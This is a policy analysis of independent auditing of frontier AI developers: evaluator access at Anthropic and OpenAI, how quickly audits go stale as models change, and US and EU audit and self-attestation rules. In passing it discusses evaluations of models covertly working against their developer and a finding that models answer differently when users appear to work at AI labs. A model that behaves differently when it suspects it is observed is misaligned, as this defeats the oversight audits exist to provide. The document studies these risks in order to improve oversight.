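In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The two companies have since given evaluators very different terms:

| Evaluator and company | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
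| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports; OpenAI may redact supporting evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Selected versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | No specific terms found |
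| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, results and documents | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers who use their own analysis tools | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what the companies promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the METR staff have company hardware and office space. Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This looks like a step towards AAL-2, because METR can examine how the company works as well as how one model behaves.

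Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remain off limits. Privacy is a good reason to protect customer data, but the best evidence that a safeguard has failed may be in a customer's conversation. METR may have to rely on Anthropic's own count of such failures unless the company can supply anonymised records. A company could also widen the exception for privileged documents by routing awkward safety discussions through its lawyers.

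Anthropic has given other evaluators less. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic will pay Faculty directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, which raises the independence problems described above.

OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. Apollo's task comes closest to auditing an attestation because it starts from specific claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish its methods and limitations, including the questions it could not assess.

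OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so simply because the information is unfavourable, Infobae reports. The promise is useful, but Apollo can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it. If OpenAI withholds a training record and cites security, Apollo may never learn whether the record was also unfavourable.

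The rules on talking to staff are tighter. Apollo's researchers may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI if anyone else approaches them. According to thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length, Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

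In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal messages and that employees help evaluators find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the assessors' teams.

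Even approved employees may be nervous about talking to auditors. OpenAI dismissed three staff in October, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who saw this happen have a reason to say less, so private interviews need legal protection if auditors are to rely on them.

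The scope of the four projects limits their value as much as the access does. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi objects that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as a compliance review would. He still welcomes the projects as reasonable pilots with credible partners.

None of the newly embedded teams appears to have published a full report yet. On 5 November, METR published an analysis of Anthropic based on an earlier, separate arrangement. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). It had interviewed researchers and seen sensitive data, including test scores for unreleased models.

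Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that METR reached its conclusions with complete independence. He also conceded that Anthropic "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the redactions were made because a full account of what caused the speed-up might help competitors speed up too. A regulator with the right to read the unredacted version could check METR's reasoning without giving competitors that help.

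None of the evaluators appears to be specifically assigned to examine the security of model weights. Existing audit methods fit the claim about weight security better than the other four claims, and a developer could let an assessor test it without revealing how it trains its models.

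## How long an audit stays valid when the AI system changes

Even an auditor with deep access sees only the models and controls that exist during the audit, and a frontier developer may release a new model a week later. A regulator that accepts self-attestations only after a "recent" audit therefore has to define "recent". For an AI company, changes to its models and controls since the audit may matter more than the number of months that have passed.

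### Three meanings of "recent"

The simplest rule is a calendar limit, under which an audit supports self-attestation for, say, twelve months. Anyone can check whether the audit has expired, but the rule treats a company that has changed nothing the same as one that has replaced its main model six times.

Under another rule, an audit expires when the company makes a material change. This follows the risk more closely, but someone has to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach conditions to their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its conditions fails. For example, an auditor might find that a filter blocks requests for help with nerve agents, provided that the developer does not retrain the filter or give the model new tools. If the developer then connected the model to a web browser, it could no longer rely on that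 finding.

Continuous monitoring replaces an audit on a single date with frequent small checks. Software could send a model the same 5,000 harmful requests every night and alert the auditor if the refusal rate fell from 99 to 96 per cent. These checks cover only what software can measure, so they would not reveal that a manager had started to overrule the safety team. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine periodic deep reviews of governance and safety culture with extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

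Experts disagree about how much monitoring can reveal. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research group Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use do not let anyone anticipate new problems. He is probably right about problems that have yet to occur, but samples could still show that a safeguard has stopped working since the audit, which is necessary information for deciding whether the audit is still valid.

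A further drawback of monitoring by people is that auditors who sit beside a company's staff for months may come to think like them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

### An audit finished on 1 June 2026

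Suppose an auditor had finished examining Anthropic's models on 1 June 2026. Anthropic then released new models on six dates before the end of September:

| Date | New Claude models | Days after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 8 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 29 |
| By 24 July | Opus 5 | Up to 53 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 92 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 113 |
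| By 29 September | Sonnet 5.5 | Up to 120 |

That is one release date every 20 days on average. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about another model, Haiku 5.5, on 7 October.

The audit could have been out of date on the day it ended, because Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 on 28 May. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary EU code, gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. An auditor with that much time would have started around 4 May and would have spent most of the audit on the previous model, unless they had access to Opus 4.8 before its release.

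The incentive model assumed that an audit loses its value gradually, but a release can make some findings obsolete in a day. For example, Anthropic reported that a file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance in a card game three times more than it had improved Opus 4.8's. Tests of Opus 4.8 with such a memory would therefore be a poor guide to what Fable 5 could do with one.

More of the audit might have carried over to Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Sonnet 5 does not advance the company's capability frontier beyond its Opus and Mythos models. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. If the auditor had found the cyber risk from Opus 4.8 acceptable, it would have had some reason to expect the same of Sonnet 5. But the system card rates Sonnet 5's alignment risk, roughly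 the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions, as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, so the auditor might still have needed to reassess that risk.

Opus 5 would have needed another review for a different reason. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. A lower price can raise the risk of misuse even if the model has no new abilities, because more people can afford to run it thousands of times.

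### Findings about a model and findings about a company

By the end of September, the findings most likely to still hold would have been those about Anthropic as an organisation, because a new model does not invalidate them. For example, an auditor might have established that staff always test a model for dangerous abilities before release, that the testers can delay a launch, and that the company logs all access to its model weights.

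An audit of a model supports statements about that model in the form the auditor tested. An audit of the developer's controls can support the part of a self-attestation about its next model that says the developer tested the model properly and followed its safety framework. Neither audit can show that the next model lacks a dangerous capability. The developer needs new test results for that, and the audit of its controls gives others a reason to believe those results.

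That reason may be weak if the auditor has only compared results. Suppose the auditor repeated the developer's tests on five models and reached the same conclusion each time. If the five were a random sample, the developer's true error rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The auditor would learn more by studying how the tests work and where they might fail. A good record with weaker models is also less reassuring when the next model is much stronger, because the old test questions may have become too easy.

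Findings about a company also go out of date, but more slowly. They may no longer hold after the company moves its model weights to a new data centre, rewrites its safety framework or loses the staff who ran the tests. Under the EU code, for example, companies must recheck at least every six months who has access to unreleased model weights.

### New York's one-year rule

New York City sets a time limit on audits of a much simpler kind of AI, software that scores or ranks job applicants. The central rule of Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using such a tool without a bias audit "within one year of the use of the tool" (quoted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

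The rule does not require a new audit when the tool changes. If a software company retrains its ranking model a week after the audit, employers can keep using it for most of a year before they need another audit. The law also does not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

Local Law 144 requires the employer to have an audit but not to pass it. Suppose a tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. The women's selection rate is 60 per cent of the men's, well below the 80 per cent often used as a warning sign in US discrimination cases. The employer would comply by publishing that figure, though it might face a claim under other laws.

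For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices to job seekers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision. For example, an employer needs an audit if it gives the software's score twice the weight of the interview, but may not need one for the same product if it reverses those weights.

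Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing report could mean that an employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is breaking the law. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers could count the employers that complied but not those that failed to comply.

The published reports may also be skewed toward good results. Nearly all of them showed ratios above 80 per cent, and the study suggests this may partly reflect how much discretion employers have. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a bad result may find it cheaper to hide the audit than to publish it.

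Later evidence also suggests that few companies took part. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits, but audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, so an audit rule can evidently change who uses a product before it changes how the product works.

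New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, and the comptroller's team found 17 potential cases among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The 17 cases are only potential violations, but the difference suggests that officials mostly did not check beyond what employers published.

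Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Lawyers and consultants expected stricter enforcement in 2026. The one-year rule itself appears not to have changed since.

A regulator of frontier AI could face the same uncertainty if developers decided privately which new models needed an audit. It could avoid this by making developers declare every new model and give reasons for any they consider exempt.

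### The EU's "similarly safe" models

The EU's Code of Practice already works partly in this way. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Before putting a new model on the market, such a company must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each major risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

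The company can skip the outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. Samwald and colleagues set these conditions for the reference model:

- The company put it on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or completed a full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
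- The company knows enough about how the model works. The code assumes this for any model the company developed itself.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- The company does not foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on all the relevant light benchmarks, within a negligible margin. The company may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
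- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards should materially increase the risk.

The company must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and explain to the AI Office how the new model meets the conditions.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code, gives the example of a hypothetical company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company can show that the large model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it may not have to repeat all the work for them. Sonnet 5 might have qualified this way for cyber risk, with Opus 4.8 as the reference model, if Opus 4.8 itself met the conditions.

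Opus 5.5 is a harder case. Anthropic's *Newsroom* describes it as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 "on most work". To use Fable 5.1 as the reference, Anthropic would need to show that Opus 5.5 scored no higher than it on any relevant benchmark, with only minor exceptions, so a match on most work would not be enough.

This resembles an audit precondition, since an earlier assessment lets the company vouch for a later model with less outside checking, but the earlier assessment need not have been independent. Under the code, a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without any outside evaluation. A newer model can too, if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The AI Office must have received the report on a newer reference model but need not have approved it.

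The company also makes the first judgement about whether the two models are similar enough. As with hiring tools in New York, this is the organisation with the most to gain from the exemption. Under the EU code, however, the company must give its reasons to the AI Office, which can challenge them.

The code does not clearly settle whether an exempt model can become the reference for the next one. If it could, small gains might add up. After six releases that each scored 2 per cent higher than the one before, the newest model would score about 13 per cent higher than the model the company had fully assessed. The code probably does not allow this, because a reference must have completed the full process and an exempt model has skipped part of it. A rule for audits should explicitly bar exempt models from serving as references.

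A reference model has no fixed expiry date. If it loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a new danger, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the skipped work on the models that depended on it. During those six months, the models can stay on the market without an outside evaluation, even though the reason for exempting them has gone.

A regulator could bring the rule much closer to an audit precondition by accepting as references only models that independent evaluators had tested, and by having one of those evaluators rerun the benchmarks on the new model. The rerun should be quick, since the code calls for light benchmarks.

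### Choosing the period and the triggers

Suppose six frontier developers each released models as often as Anthropic did that summer, once every 20 days:

| Rule | New releases before the next audit | Audits a year for all six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every twelve months | About 18 | 6 |
| Audit every six months | About 9 | 12 |
| Audit every three months | 4 or 5 | 24 |
| Audit every release | None | About 110 |

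If each audit took 20 business days, auditing every release would keep about nine teams busy all year. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, so each team could be large. Companies would also have to keep answering auditors' questions. Industry critics of an earlier draft of the EU code complained that reviews every six months would divert safety engineers into redundant paperwork.

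With a twelve-month rule, by contrast, one audit might have to support self-attestations about 18 later releases. Triggers can reduce this problem by directing auditors to the changes most likely to matter:

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New release | Opus 5.5 | Research models used only inside the company |
| Capability jump | A higher score on a test of virology skills | Gains that the test cannot measure |
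| Changed safeguard | A retrained filter | An old filter that attackers have learned to defeat |
| New deployment | Access to email, or many more users | Changes in the model itself |
| Incident or near miss | Agents break into another company's systems | Problems that nobody has noticed |
| Better test method | A new way to draw out hidden abilities | Weaknesses in tests that nobody has re-examined |

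The EU code treats most of these as reasons for a company to update its own risk report. It also requires an update every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. One exception applies if the company will release a more capable model within a month, so a company that releases models often might rarely have to update the report on an older model that people still use.

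A jump in capability seems the most natural trigger for a new audit, but it is hard to define. If the audited model scored 97 per cent on a test, a far more capable successor could score at most three points more. Auditors would need to replace tests with harder ones as models approached the maximum score, then run the old model on the new tests to compare the two fairly.

Deployment can change without a new model. In July, Willison reported that Anthropic had dropped a plan to withdraw Fable 5 from subscribers, though only those on its more expensive plans would keep it. An auditor who had judged the risk assuming that most users would soon lose access would have needed to reassess it. New internal uses should prompt the same reassessment, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

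An audit can also expire because auditors learn something new. In August, according to Krywko, Transluce reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. They tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who posed as a lab researcher in June might reasonably want to repeat some tests.

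The deadline for a new audit should depend on whether the developer controls the change. The EU code requires a company to finish its new assessment before it puts a deliberately changed model on the market, but gives it a "reasonable" time after an incident. An audit rule could make the same distinction but should set a fixed number of days after an incident, because a developer under commercial pressure is likely to interpret "reasonable" as allowing a long delay.

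A workable combination would be a yearly audit of each company's controls, a short comparison by an outside evaluator at every release, and a full model audit whenever the comparison or another trigger required it. Suppose each yearly audit took 40 business days, each comparison took two, and a quarter of the 110 releases needed a full audit. Auditing the six developers would then take about four teams instead of nine. If half the releases needed a full audit, it would take about six teams, so much of the saving depends on triggers that catch real changes but ignore trivial ones.

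## What frontier AI developers must report and have audited

California already requires frontier developers to report on their own safety, and New York and Illinois will too from 1 January 2027. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. But no US state makes a frontier developer pass an audit before it accepts the developer's reports, and neither does the European Union for general-purpose models.

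### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI about every three months. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident.

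*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to manage the risks while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. But the law doesn't require an audit. A developer must explain in its framework how it uses outside assessors, but it decides how much they do. Officials therefore depend largely on what companies disclose and on employees who come forward. The report argues that California needs to strengthen outside assessment.

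SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company with these duties.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended this year, requires much the same reports but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

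Illinois' SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers will send their internal risk summaries to the state's emergency management agency, as the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains. Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $3 million per violation.

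Illinois adds a requirement that developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also covers the auditor's access and the publication of results, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The audit duty begins a year after the reporting duties. A developer that releases models every 20 days, as Anthropic did last summer, would publish about 18 reports in 2027 before it needed its first audit. If the 2028 audit went badly, the developer could apparently keep filing reports as before, although it might face penalties for not following its framework.

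### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, with money measured over the previous three years:

| Developer | Threshold | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | None |
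| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The yearly audit, plus a licensed IVO that judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

A developer could pass the yearly audit by following a weak framework exactly. The IVO should catch this, because it must judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

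The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, requires the IVO to issue a report at least every six months. The IVO sends it to the developer and to a new official in the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't keep a bad result to itself. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will fix any faults, and the IVO has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must file its own report with the government and include the IVO's opinion.

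This is the closest any of the American rules comes to requiring an audit before self-attestation. The government gets a company's self-report only after an outside body has examined the company. But that body's opinion can be unfavourable, and the developer can keep releasing models in the meantime.

The developer's public report on a new model doesn't depend on either check. The developer may not knowingly include an inaccurate statement in that report, and the penalty is up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. A knowingly false statement left online for 90 days could bring a penalty of up to $90 million. The rule for the report that follows an IVO assessment is stricter because the penalty covers any material misrepresentation or omission, and the text does not require proof that the developer knew about it.

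Under the bill, if an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, or that a statement in the developer's earlier post-assessment report has become misleading, it must tell the government within seven days.

The bill relies more on the threat of losing a licence than on lawsuits to keep IVOs careful. An IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. It could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a suitable fix. An IVO might respond by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

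The bill bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The statement covers only the company's name, offices, owners and contacts. Congress could also require a passed audit that is still current, but it would have to raise the penalty, which is only $10,000 a day.

The bill has not passed, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January. Its original version would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte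 and add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. It commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that reads the results.

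The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. The National Law Review points out that it sets no auditor qualifications, no independence standards and no duty to publish audit reports. The public may have to rely on a company's own statement that it passed, which would be another self-attestation. A false public statement could still break consumer protection or securities law. The accord suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

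### Two kinds of EU rule

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly and also regulates "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by what people use them for.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure their models and keep technical documents for the European Commission. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that breaks the rules or gives misleading answers to its requests for information can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

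The Act doesn't require an independent audit of these models before release. The voluntary code normally calls for outside evaluation, with an exemption for "similarly safe" models. Even then, a company doesn't need the Commission to approve the results before selling the model.

Some makers of high-risk systems will have to pass an outside examination before declaring that their product meets the law, while others will rely on their own checks. For example, once the high-risk rules take effect, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will check its own quality system and technical documents, sign the declaration and attach the CE mark.

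A company that sells face recognition software must go to a notified body if it has not fully applied the official technical standards. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. It audits the company's quality system and examines the product's technical documents, and the company may sign its declaration only if it passes both checks. The product certificate lasts up to four years. The notified body also carries out periodic audits and must approve changes that could affect compliance.

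This second route is the only true audit precondition among these rules, but it doesn't apply to a frontier model just because the model is powerful. A face recognition company can also avoid it by applying the standards in full, and a company that does use it normally chooses and pays the notified body, as the plants chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's ordinary audits. A four-year certificate would also last far too long for a developer that replaces its main model several times a year.

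| Rule | Who checks | Maximum penalty for a false statement | Must an audit come first? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | State officials; no required audit | $1 million per violation | No | In force |
| RAISE Act | State officials; no required audit | $1 million, then $3 million | No | Starts January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | $3 million per violation | No | Starts January 2027 |
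| FRONTIER Act | Yearly auditor, and an IVO for the largest developers | $1 million a day | No, but one report must include the IVO's opinion | Not passed |
| White House Accord | External auditor or evaluator | None | No | Voluntary |
| EU, general-purpose models | The Commission, if it investigates | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No | In force |
| EU, high-risk, own check | The maker | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No | Not yet in effect |
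| EU, high-risk, outside check | Notified body | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes | Not yet in effect |

### Who wants mandatory audits

OpenAI supports the audit mandate in the FRONTIER Act but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company argues that the risks of advanced AI will spread beyond a few laboratories. It may also have a commercial motive, since a mandate would bind competitors that spend less on safety. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, a group that wants to slow AI development, told CBS that companies probably won't take strong enough measures unless governments step in.

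The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement on Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. The institute wants existing state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready, and it wants some of the auditing provisions clarified. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into law, because good practice changes too fast for legislation to keep up.

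The Trump administration accepts outside audits in the accord but resists mandatory oversight. Its executive order of 2 June says that the government's testing framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. In February, the administration told a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate.

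Representative Josh Gottheimer wants stricter oversight than private audits. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his view that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a covered model before release. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. This is closer to licensing each model than to making audits a condition for self-attestation, because developers could not earn the right to attest to their later models.

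Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, thinks lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, preferably with help from established standards bodies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he made this case on a 1 December panel with Doug Fiefia, the author of the Utah bill. Fiefia said Utah lawmakers were considering mandatory audits but worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

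### A worked design

Suppose a regulator applied an audit precondition to a developer that earns $8 billion a year and releases a model every 20 days. While the developer had a current audit, a senior official there could sign most of its safety statements without outside approval. Without one, the developer could still release models, but an outside evaluator would first have to confirm every statement, which would take about 20 business days each time.

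The entry audit would cover:

- who can copy the model weights, with a trial break-in
- the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, which the auditor would repeat on its most capable models, including any it uses only internally
- each safeguard, tested separately
- activity logs from the company's own AI agents, in a sample that the auditor picks
- whether recent releases followed the safety framework, with private staff interviews
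- whether the past year's safety statements were accurate

The regulator would assign the auditor, pay it from a pooled fund and re-check some of the auditor's work. The auditor would rate the developer's safety and the accuracy of its self-attestation separately, as under the NHS toolkit, so a developer could pass with a moderate weakness only if it had disclosed the weakness.

After passing, the developer could vouch for some things and not others:

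| Statement at a later release | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| We ran every test in our framework on the final version | The developer |
| Only people on the approved list can reach the weights | The developer |
| The new model is no more dangerous than the audited one | The developer, after an evaluator has rerun a short set of tests |
| This more capable model cannot help to make a biological weapon | An outside evaluator |
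| Our new safeguard works | An outside evaluator |

Suppose the developer passes its audit on 1 March. In April it wants to release a smaller model. An evaluator spends two business days comparing it with the audited one and finds nothing worse, so the official signs the statement. In June a larger model does much better on a virology test. An outside evaluator therefore examines its biological risks for 20 business days before release, but the developer can still vouch for its weight security, which hasn't changed.

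In September a spot check shows that a statement the developer made in May was false. The developer said it had tested the final version of a model, but its staff had tested an earlier one, and a manager knew. The developer loses the right to self-attest. It would have kept that right if it had corrected the statement within, say, ten business days of finding the error.

A developer would also lose the right to self-attest after twelve months without a new audit, or if it refused an auditor access. A new model, a changed safeguard or an incident would suspend only the statements it affected.

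A developer that failed the entry audit would get a list of faults and could apply again as soon as it had fixed them. It would keep filing reports in the meantime, so the regulator could still monitor it. The regulator would need a separate emergency power for a model that seemed immediately dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding.

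The threat of delayed releases could deter false statements far better than the state fines. Suppose each week of delay costs this developer $10 million, and a quarter of its 18 yearly releases need a full outside examination anyway. Losing the right to self-attest would delay each of the other 13 or 14 by a further 3.6 weeks, at a total cost of about $490 million a year. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, a false statement would cost the developer about $98 million on average, compared with $200,000 if the only penalty were California's maximum fine for one violation. The real figure would be lower, because the developer would probably combine some releases to reduce the delay.

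### Objections and replies

The cost of audits looks manageable for the largest companies. By the previous section's estimate, about four audit teams could serve six developers. If each team had 15 people at $500,000 a year each, the total would be $30 million a year, or $5 million per developer. That is 0.15 per cent of the AI spending that would make a company "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. The developers' staff time and the computing power for the tests would add to this.

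A delay of 20 business days is a more serious drawback, and it can harm safety as well as profits. If a developer finds that a safeguard has failed, users are better off getting a repair immediately than waiting a month for an audited one. The regulator should let developers release such repairs immediately and have them checked afterwards. It should also act if developers start calling ordinary upgrades repairs.

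New entrants have good reason to worry. A flat fee of $5 million would be 10 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earned $50 million, but only 0.025 per cent for one that earned $20 billion. Large developers may also have more influence over the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes an August White House meeting on frontier AI rules that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

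Charging audit fees in proportion to revenue would remove much of the burden on small companies, and exempting them is riskier. The FRONTIER Act's audit duties apply only to companies that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold, so a laboratory that had spent $10 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would need no audit. A pooled fund could instead pay for such a company's audits until it had revenue.

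If developers need an audit before they can release a model, a shortage of auditors could block releases altogether. A shortage of assessors helped cause the CMMC suspension. The FRONTIER Act would start its IVO requirement a year after the government licensed the first IVO able to take on a client, but one IVO could not serve every very large developer. A better rule would apply the requirement to developers one at a time as audit teams became available. It would also let a developer release its model if the regulator could not supply an auditor by a fixed date, with a notice that no independent auditor had checked the developer's claims. Gottheimer's bill similarly allows release if the government misses its deadline. Virginia is preparing for the shortage and has asked a commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition.

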